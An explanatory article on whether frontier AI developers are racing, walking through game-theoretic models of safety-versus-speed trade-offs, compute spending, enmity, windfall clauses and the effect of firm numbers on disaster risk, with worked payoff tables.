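# How research direction and compute spending shape competition between AI developers

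## What does it mean to say that AI developers are racing?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that they compete for customers, capital and researchers. Journalists, politicians and the companies' own employees often call this competition a race. They usually mean it as an accusation that the companies are going faster than they should, and that each does so because of the others. Outsiders can partly observe three things that might help them judge whether this is true: how much computing capacity a developer buys, what research it uses that capacity for, and how close its models come to the best in existence.

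A developer races when it develops AI faster, or with less safety effort, than it would without rivals. Safety effort means the testing, research and security work that makes a system less likely to cause harm. Most of the difficulty in studying racing comes from this comparison, because nobody can observe how the same company would act without its competitors.

The events of September 2026 show why a looser definition is inadequate. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for pacing,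 which means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

Coxon and Amodei could both be right. A chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still run a company that races, if fear of rivals keeps it at its present speed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But Amodei also wrote that since about the summer, the main cause of faster progress had been AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A company with no competitors would have sped up for that reason too, so speed alone cannot show whether Coxon's charge is true.

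### Faster than what?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this comparison with an economic model of three laboratories in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what fraction of its computing capacity to devote to research that makes its models more capable. More research ends the period sooner but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the stakes of all three. Finishing early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. Under these conditions, the laboratories devote 50 percent of their capacity to research and finish in 18 months. When Gan instead awards the prize by lottery, so that finishing early no longer improves the odds of winning, they devote 0.33 percent and take 55 months. This difference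 in finishing time is racing in the sense defined earlier.

Gan set the 50 percent and the 18 months in advance and then tuned the strength of the contest until racing laboratories would choose them, so these figures are not measurements. The useful part is the procedure, which keeps the technology, the money and the dangers the same and removes only the reward for being ahead.

"No rivals" can mean two things. In the lottery case, the other laboratories still exist, and each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds. Setting the number of laboratories to one in Gan's equations removes that distortion too, and the lone laboratory takes 69 months. Gan calculates the same pace for a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once. For most purposes the difference between 55 and 69 months matters little, since both are so far from 18.

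A developer with no competitors would still have reasons to move quickly. Profits that arrive sooner are worth more (Gan discounts them at 3 percent a year). The developer might also want to save lives sooner. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure existed.

Some economists use "racing" to mean a speed, whatever its cause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a model in which two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one, and racing means speed one. This definition is convenient for a mathematical game but would mislead an observer of real companies. In the same model, firms that follow a strategy of restraint go at full speed while their systems remain below the level that safety research can handle, because there is no danger yet and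 waiting gains nothing. They slow down only on reaching that level. A firm that trails the leader also goes at full speed under this strategy. An observer who saw only the firms' speeds could not tell whether they were restrained or reckless until danger began.

### Competition that is not racing

Developers also compete as ordinary businesses do, by cutting prices, answering queries faster and adding features. They do these things because of their rivals, but this counts as racing only if it also makes capabilities advance sooner or reduces safety effort. Karpf (2026) uses the word more loosely in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* when he describes companies in an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Competition for market share may well lead to racing, but that link needs evidence. Amodei's "race to the top", in which companies compete over whose product is safest,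 is close to the opposite of racing, because the rivalry increases safety effort.

Definitions in the risk literature tend not to compare what developers do with what they would prefer to do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes competitive dynamics as developers or states "rapidly developing, deploying, and applying AI systems" for strategic or economic advantage, with a higher risk of unsafe releases. A company with a monopoly could do all of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closer to making the comparison. In its example, one company trims its safety testing to release sooner, and the others feel pressure to match it. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions hardly change.

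Competition can also slow developers down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare when two firms would release a technology that may prove unsafe with the release dates that would maximise their joint profit. If the first to release wins a large share of the market, both may release too early. But if testing before release is imprecise and the two technologies are very similar, each firm may prefer to wait and let the other find out whether the technology is safe.

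An essay in Lawfare on rivalry between countries raises a more basic objection to the race metaphor. It argues that the metaphor fails because there is no finish line and because knowledge leaks, so a leader's acceleration often helps its competitors catch up. Both points may be correct, but they count against the metaphor more than against the definition. A developer can hurry because of its rivals even if there is no finish line. Leaks make hurrying less profitable, but companies may still hurry out of fear.

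*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on people who played a simplified development game. Their willingness to take the unsafe option depended on what their opponent had just done and on whether they were behind, and their taste for risk alone could not explain it. Although the players were not running companies, the result supports the idea that having rivals changes how developers behave.

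### Drivers and signals

A driver of racing changes how fast rivals develop AI, while a signal gives outsiders evidence that they are racing. Buying chips, the direction of research and closeness to the best existing system could each be a driver, a signal, both or neither.

Suppose developer A announces that it will buy enough chips to double its stock. Developer B had planned to keep its own orders level, but its directors now fear that A will train a better model first, so they double their order too and bring the next training run forward. In this case, A's purchase is a driver. If B had already settled its orders and timetable and would keep to them whatever A did, the purchase would still be a signal of A's earlier decision to try to finish ahead of B, but it would have no effect on B's speed. The purchase is a driver only if B would have gone slower without it.

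The difference matters to anyone who wants to intervene. A rule against very large purchases would ease the pressure on B in the first case. In the second, it would leave B's timetable unchanged, and if A responded by buying quietly, outsiders would also lose a source of evidence.

Developers may buy many of their chips to meet customer demand rather than to keep up with rivals. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that fast growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing capacity faster than the world's total capacity has grown. A company with more paying customers needs more chips to serve them, and would need them even if it had no rivals.

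A developer's choice of research can be both a sign of racing and a driver of it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes to define pacing by where resources go. Under its proposal, once the automation of AI research crossed a threshold of serious risk, developers would have incentives to move computing capacity and talent from the risky work into serving users, building applications or making further automation safer. A developer that moves chips the other way may be planning to get ahead, and if rivals hear of the move and copy it, the move also becomes a driver of racing. A small gap between developers could drive racing too, because a leader might skip tests for fear of a rival two months behind. But two developers may also be close because each learns from what the other publishes, in which case the small gap is poor evidence of racing.

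### Compute and its uses

Compute means computing capacity, which includes chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Developers use it for training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, over huge amounts of data, until the model performs well. Experiments are the many smaller runs in which researchers test ideas before committing to a large one. Inference means running a finished model, most often to answer customers. Research compute is all the compute used to develop models rather than serve customers. It includes inference that developers run internally, for example to generate data for the next training run.

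Gan divides the total into customer service, capability research (the research share) and safety research. A developer with 50 percent in capability research and 5 percent in safety has 45 percent left for customers, and can increase one share only by reducing another. Real data centres are less flexible than this division suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that some of the capacity serving OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers sits with cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the developer may be unable to switch it to research. A large total can therefore overstate how much capacity a company could use to race.

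### Frontier, lead and hazard

The frontier is the capability level of the most capable AI system, whether or not its developer has released it. Fudenberg and Koh define it as the higher of their two firms' capabilities. A lead is the distance between the most advanced developer and a rival. Fudenberg and Koh measure it in units of capability, while Gan measures it in months by comparing arrival dates. A fixed gap in capability amounts to fewer months when progress is quick.

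Hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not yet happened. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of a disaster that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because December's hazard applies only if the company got through November without a disaster.

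When a developer pauses, the pause affects two kinds of hazard differently. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every gain in capability. A pause stops step hazard at once, but state hazard continues and falls only as safety research catches up.

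It also matters which firms a disaster harms. In the games of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, one firm's disaster ends every firm's profits. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a company whose risk-taking causes an accident loses everything it has earned, while its competitor carries on.

### Payoff tables and equilibrium

Game theorists describe a situation like this by listing each side's options and the payoffs from each combination of choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, two companies choose in every round between a safe option, which moves them forward by 1 step, and an unsafe one, which moves them by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that always chose the unsafe option would typically cover 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for one that always chose the safe option. The company in front takes the prize. In an older version, from *Artificial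 Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market's benefit each round in proportion to their speed. At speeds of 1.5 and 1, an unsafe team would get 60 percent of the benefit when competing against a safe one.

In a single-round example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, compete for a prize of 100. A fast developer beats a careful one, and developers at equal speed split the prize. A fast developer's project has a 20 percent chance of failing, in which case its share of the prize goes to no one. The first number in each cell is A's average payoff and the second is B's.

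| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A is fast** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

If B is careful, A earns 80 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 40 by going fast and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had been careful. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. It is also racing by the definition above, because a developer with no rival would earn the full prize of 100 by being careful and an average of only 80 by going fast.

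Economists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common assumption that AI development must follow it, and in the table the pattern depends on the chance of failure. If that chance rises from 20 to 60 percent, going fast against a careful rival yields 40, less than the 50 from being careful too, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Mutual speed also remains an equilibrium, at 20 each, because a developer that slowed down alone would get nothing. Which of the two occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

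Racing can lead to an expected loss, not just a smaller profit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the model, above a certain number of firms, they all race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

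In Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm can change speed at any moment and see what the other has done. Mutual pacing cannot last when the hazard is low, and unconditional racing is not an equilibrium when it is high. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and a firm that prefers pacing cannot reach it just by slowing down, because the result depends on how its rival responds.

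## Why would a developer give up safety to get ahead?

Safety work takes time, and a developer that spends this time may lose to one that does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was among the first papers to model this trade-off mathematically. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and researchers have extended or disputed it in many later models of AI races.

### Skill minus caution

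Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, which covers its talent, money and other resources. Each team's capability is random and equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

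The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much the team dislikes a rival's win. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

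In this model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety (a level of 1), because it would win anyway and precautions could only help it. Any lower level is therefore a result of competition.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

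s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or more simply s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. It has no reason to go lower, since it is already winning and would only add danger. Going higher would tempt the second team to cut corners and win.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the lead is 0.2, so the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Losing also gives it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to try. Had the leader chosen a safety of 0.6, the second team could have won with just under 0.4, which beats the 0.3 it would get by losing. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could have chosen complete safety without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

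The stronger team wins this race and would also have won if both teams had been completely safe, so the 60 percent risk does not change who comes first.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) see a similar trade-off in the making of the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations and tests. His team showed that this was improbable, but he and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the hurry partly to American uncertainty about how far Germany had got.

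### More teams, more enmity, less room for skill

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. They do this for three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so the cut raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. These two effects balance when s = µ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1). Both safety levels are capped at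 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster for a few cases, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

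More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because adding teams narrows the gaps between them. The average lead with n teams is µ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

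More enmity raises the risk in all three situations. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce it by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That point rarely decides the race if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.1. As µ approaches zero, the teams give up safety altogether.

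The three authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. Whether it is safer for each team to know only its own capability or for everyone to know them all depends on the values used in the model. In the last row of the table, with low enmity and little weight on skill, public knowledge is safer. As skill gains weight, private knowledge becomes safer, because it leads to danger only if every team happens to be weak, while public knowledge leads to danger whenever the top two teams are close in capability. Later models, in which luck helps to decide the winner, change this comparison again.

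### A race of many rounds

Developers earn money along the way and decide about safety many times, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models both. Two developers move through W rounds towards a large final prize, B. In each round they also share a smaller benefit, b, in proportion to their speed. A developer that plays SAFE pays a cost, c, and moves at speed 1, while one that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s (the letter now stands for speed).

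With c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5, a developer's payoff in a single round is as follows.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Play SAFE** | b/2 − c = 1.0 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Play UNSAFE** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2.0 |

In a single round, a developer earns 1.4 more by choosing UNSAFE than by choosing SAFE, whatever its rival does. It saves 1 in safety costs and gains 0.4 from the extra market share that its speed brings. If both developers choose UNSAFE, each earns 2.0, compared with 1.0 if both choose SAFE, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma and gives neither developer a reason to be careful.

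A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and playing UNSAFE half the time halves that risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* uses a more recent game with the same structure.

Han and colleagues add a simple form of regulation. In each round, there is some chance that others find out about unsafe work. If they do, nobody uses the product, so the developer earns nothing from it and a SAFE rival takes the whole benefit. If this chance is 50 percent, playing UNSAFE against a SAFE rival earns 1.2, only slightly more than the 1.0 from playing SAFE. Against an UNSAFE rival, SAFE becomes the better choice, earning 1.8 compared with 1.5 for UNSAFE.

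Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others are conditionally SAFE, which means that they start with SAFE and then copy whatever the rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 such developers to find which strategy the population holds most of the time. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the developer is to adopt the other's strategy.

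### Short races and long races

Suppose the final prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds at SAFE speed. The prize is then worth 100 a round, far more than the 4 that the developers share each round. An UNSAFE developer finishes in two-thirds of the time, so it earns the prize at a rate of 150 a round, and a SAFE rival gets none of it. These are the average payoffs per round over the whole race if the disaster risk is 60 percent and there is no chance of detection.

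| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always UNSAFE** | 61 | 31 |

Over the whole race, the two developers do face a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 31 when they could have had 51.

Whether a short race has this form depends on the disaster risk, p. Two SAFE developers do better than two UNSAFE ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent at a speed, s, of 1.5. In the simulated population, SAFE prevails only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Han and colleagues get this second threshold by comparing what each strategy earns against a rival that is equally likely to be SAFE or UNSAFE. Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers end up UNSAFE even though they would all be better off if they were all SAFE. Han and colleagues see a need for rules to restrain the developers only in this range. With five developers, the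 range widens to between 33 and 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one UNSAFE developer, which then wins.

Retaliation deters bad behaviour in many repeated games, but not in a short race. A conditionally SAFE developer responds only after the first round, when its UNSAFE rival is already half a step ahead. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and wins the whole prize.

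*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore tests stronger responses. A SAFE developer can slow an UNSAFE one, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or it can speed up another SAFE one. Either way, it loses some speed itself. If the punishment is harsh enough to stop both developers, safety prevails across the whole range from 33 to 78 percent. But punishment can also hold back innovation where the risk is low, and rewards avoid this problem.

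Long races turn out differently because almost all of the payoff comes from income along the way. If the same prize takes a million rounds to reach, it adds only 0.01 a round. Two SAFE developers earn 1 each per round, and two UNSAFE ones earn 2 × (1 − p) each, where p is the risk of disaster. Without detection, developers as a group therefore earn more by being UNSAFE as long as p is below 50 percent. In Han and colleagues' model, however, conditionally SAFE players displace UNSAFE ones once p passes 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, the population is more careful than would maximize its earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that range.

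This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the equations assume that the conditionally SAFE player never suffers a disaster of its own, even though it plays UNSAFE in every round but the first against an UNSAFE rival. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would rise from 25 to 50 percent and the zone of excessive care would disappear. Detection can bring the zone back. With a 50 percent chance of detection in each round, players that are always SAFE displace UNSAFE ones at any level of risk, although two UNSAFE developers would earn more than two SAFE ones when the risk is below 33 percent. In both cases, "better" refers only to the developers' own earnings and leaves out harm to the public, which a regulator would have to include.

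### What if there is no single winner?

The models in Armstrong et al. and Han et al. both give the whole prize to whoever finishes first. In the short race, this rule matters more than the size of the speed advantage. An UNSAFE developer only 1 percent faster would still take everything, and the developers would still face a dilemma at any disaster risk between 1 and 67 percent.

If the two developers split the final prize in proportion to their speed, an UNSAFE developer would get 60 percent of it against a SAFE rival. UNSAFE would then be the better choice only if the risk of disaster were below about 17 percent against a SAFE rival, or below 20 percent against an UNSAFE one. These thresholds leave out the smaller earnings along the way and the value of finishing early. The conclusion that a short race leads to unsafe development over most levels of risk would no longer hold.

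Sharing has a similar effect in the other model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a team, because the winner keeps less and the donations may do some good. This has exactly the same effect as reducing enmity. If, in the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the teams pledge half the prize and dislike the donations 40 percent as much as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.31. The leader's safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the chance of disaster drops from 60 to 36 percent. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

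The prize may also be smaller than developers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The objection in Lawfare that AI competition has no finish line also suggests a smaller prize. If nobody wins outright, the long race, with its steady income, describes the competition better.

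Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, using a number they call decisiveness to set how strongly a better score improves a team's odds. If two scores differ by 0.1, the better team wins 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 99 percent of the time at 50. Low decisiveness usually makes the race safer, because a team gains little by giving up safety. The leader's exact rule of Δ/e then no longer applies.

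The original model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the loser's system can cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous the more the outcome depends on the loser's precautions. Each side then bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other. The original model understates the danger of racing in this case.

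### How bad is a disaster?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. At an enmity of 1, both are worth zero, so a team that expects to lose risks nothing by gambling with safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove this limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause and put safety first. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure the researchers base on surveys of experts. A country that pauses can still win, but is less likely to.

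Whether the countries race or pause depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. Suppose that the countries are equally capable, that the loser gets nothing, and that a racing country beats a pausing one 82 percent of the time. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a win is good, both countries race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. In between, there are two equilibria, one where both race and one where both pause, and the outcome depends on trust. So, unlike in the original model, two closely matched rivals don't necessarily give up safety.

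*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the gloomier conclusion that a shared catastrophe does not affect either side's choice. The disagreement depends on whether a developer believes that its own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. If it expects the same danger whoever wins, even the prospect of extinction gives it no reason to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint does reduce the danger, so the size of the catastrophe affects the developer's choice.

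### What if safety costs less speed?

In the score c − s, each unit of safety cancels a unit of capability. If it cancelled only half a unit, the second team would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader could double its own safety, from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example. If safety did not lower the score at all, every team would choose complete safety and the race would do no harm. Some precautions may help a developer win, for instance by making its products more reliable, but the model leaves these out.

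Cheaper safety does not necessarily make AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. A developer that can buy the same safety for less may spend the savings on performance. The research organisation GovAI built an interactive tool, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, to explore whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. Developers can also buy capability, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources per firm always hasten AGI but can raise or lower the risk.

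### What if developers can respond, or think ahead?

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety only once. When firms can keep adjusting their choices, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game, there may be no single predicted outcome. Faster safety research does not necessarily prevent racing. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can be an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can at full speed.

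The players in Han's model change their behaviour by copying whoever is doing well. This may suit a large population of start-ups, but it fits poorly with a few large companies that can study each other's incentives. The 78 percent threshold depends on this assumption. If two developers instead calculate their best responses to each other in the short race, with a final prize of 10,000 and no detection, both being SAFE becomes an equilibrium once the disaster risk passes about 67 percent. However, both being UNSAFE remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches about 99 percent, because a SAFE developer earns almost nothing against an UNSAFE one. A high risk of disaster therefore does not ensure safety among developers who already expect each other to be UNSAFE.

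When developers imitate one another, how often they give up safety also depends on who copies whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* repeats the game on networks. The results hardly change when each player interacts only with its four neighbours on a grid. But when a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe development becomes much less common in both short and long races. In these uneven networks, a smaller range of risks calls for regulation, and regulators might influence the whole population through a few well-connected developers.

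Han's three strategies do not fully describe human players either. To interpret how people played a similar game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a fourth strategy, which opens with UNSAFE and then responds to the rival. Two players who both open with UNSAFE and then copy each other would stay UNSAFE for the rest of the race, even if each would have played SAFE against a SAFE opponent.

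## Does buying more compute make the race faster or more dangerous?

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on how many firms are competing. Firms spend on speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and on safety, which lowers the chance that their AGI causes an existential disaster but delays its arrival.

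### A small version of the model

The formulas and numbers in this example are a simplification for illustration, not those of the working paper, but they reproduce its main results.

The model has n identical firms, each with resources R. Each firm spends a share z of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. R is scaled so that a firm with R = 1 that spent everything on speed would reach AGI in one year on average. Spending on safety delays AGI, so the same firm at z = 0.25 would take four years on average.

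The race ends when the first firm reaches AGI. Its AGI causes a disaster with probability z. If it does, every firm loses 1. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize of 1 and the others get nothing. Firms discount future gains and losses at r = 10 percent a year.

When AGI arrives, each firm has a 1/n chance of being the winner. The average value of AGI's arrival to a firm is therefore

A = (1 − z)/n − z.

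The firms have to wait for AGI, so being in the race is worth less than this today, or costs less if A is negative:

V = A × nzR/(r + nzR).

The fraction on the right is close to 1 when AGI is near and close to 0 when it is far away.

Each firm then chooses its z. Reaching AGI first is worth (1 − z) − z, or 1 − 2z, to the firm that does it, and it gets there at a rate of zR a year. Raising z slightly increases this expected gain at a rate of R(1 − 4z). It also ends the race sooner, and the firm then gives up V, the value of still being in it. The firm stops adding speed when these two effects balance:

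1 − 4z = V, or z = (1 − V)/4.

A firm that expects neither to gain nor to lose from the race puts 25 percent of its resources into speed. A firm that expects to gain is more careful, because hurrying puts that gain at risk, while a firm that expects to lose hurries more.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Suppose the industry has total resources of 1, divided equally among one, two, three or six firms. In this example, the speed share equals the chance of disaster when AGI arrives.

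| Firms | Resources per firm | Speed share and chance of disaster | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 years | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 22.1% | 4.5 years | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 27.9% | 3.6 years | −0.16 |

The industry has the same resources in every row, so the rise from 14.5 percent is the effect of racing. Six firms put almost twice as much of those resources into speed as one firm does. A lone firm is sure of the prize and bears the full loss from any disaster, so it can take its time. Each of six firms has only a one-in-six chance of the prize and can lose everything through another firm's mistake, so it has much less to protect by going slowly.

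The last row also shows why firms might race towards AGI even if they expect it to harm them. Each of the six would, on average, be better off if AGI never arrived. But winning is worth 0.44 to a firm, while a rival's win is worth −0.28. A firm that dropped out would still face the disaster and would lose its chance of the prize. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda likewise says that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well try to win.

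This could also explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita argues that such requests may be partly self-interested, since a common rule would relieve firms of the pressure to give up safety.

### Giving every firm more resources

Now suppose that each firm's own resources rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, and the number of firms stays the same.

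| Firms | Chance of disaster, before and after | Average wait for AGI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% → 14.5% | 44 → 6.9 years |
| 2 | 23.9% → 21.4% | 21 → 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% → 25.0% | 13 → 1.3 years |
| 6 | 27.4% → 29.1% | 6.1 → 0.6 years |

With more resources, AGI arrives much sooner in every case. The chance of disaster falls with one or two firms, stays the same with three and rises with six. This is because, in the formula for V, an earlier arrival makes both expected gains and expected losses count for more today. With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI's arrival, so V rises and they become more careful. With six, each expects to lose, so V falls further below zero and they hurry more. With three, the expected value is zero, so they are as careful as before.

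Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define a critical market size above which firms lose from AGI on average and extra resources increase the risk. In smaller markets, firms gain on average and extra resources reduce the risk.

In the example, the critical number is 2 + 1/D, where D is the harm a disaster does to a firm divided by the value of the prize. It is 3 when the harm equals the value of the prize, and 12 when the harm is a tenth of that value. The more a disaster would hurt the firms, the fewer competitors it takes before they should expect AGI to leave them worse off. Nobody knows the real value of D, and it is hard to count the firms that are seriously in the race, so we can't use the model to determine which side of the critical number the AI industry is on.

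With two firms, larger budgets lower the chance of disaster once AGI arrives, but that figure ignores how soon it arrives. With the smaller budgets, two firms have about a 21 percent chance of reaching AGI within five years and about a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in that time. With the larger budgets, they will probably reach AGI within five years, and the chance of a disaster in that time is about 19 percent. Someone who thinks governments or independent researchers could use the extra years to reduce the danger has good reason to prefer the smaller budgets, even though the model gives them a higher risk of disaster once AGI arrives.

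### What follows for policy, and what the model leaves out

Restricting compute does not always help in this model. When there are few firms, it may delay AGI but leave less room for safety. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a publicly funded AI project that puts safety first, since private competitors might respond by becoming more careful.

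A firm acting alone can sometimes gain by committing to put less of its resources into speed, but only if the cut is small, and its rival gains more than it does. In the example with two well-funded firms, each puts 21.4 percent of its resources into speed and values its place in the race at 0.146. If one firm commits to 20 percent, the other drops to 21.0 percent, and the first firm's value rises to 0.149 and its rival's to 0.160. If the first firm instead commits to 10 percent, its own value falls to 0.124 because it loses too often.

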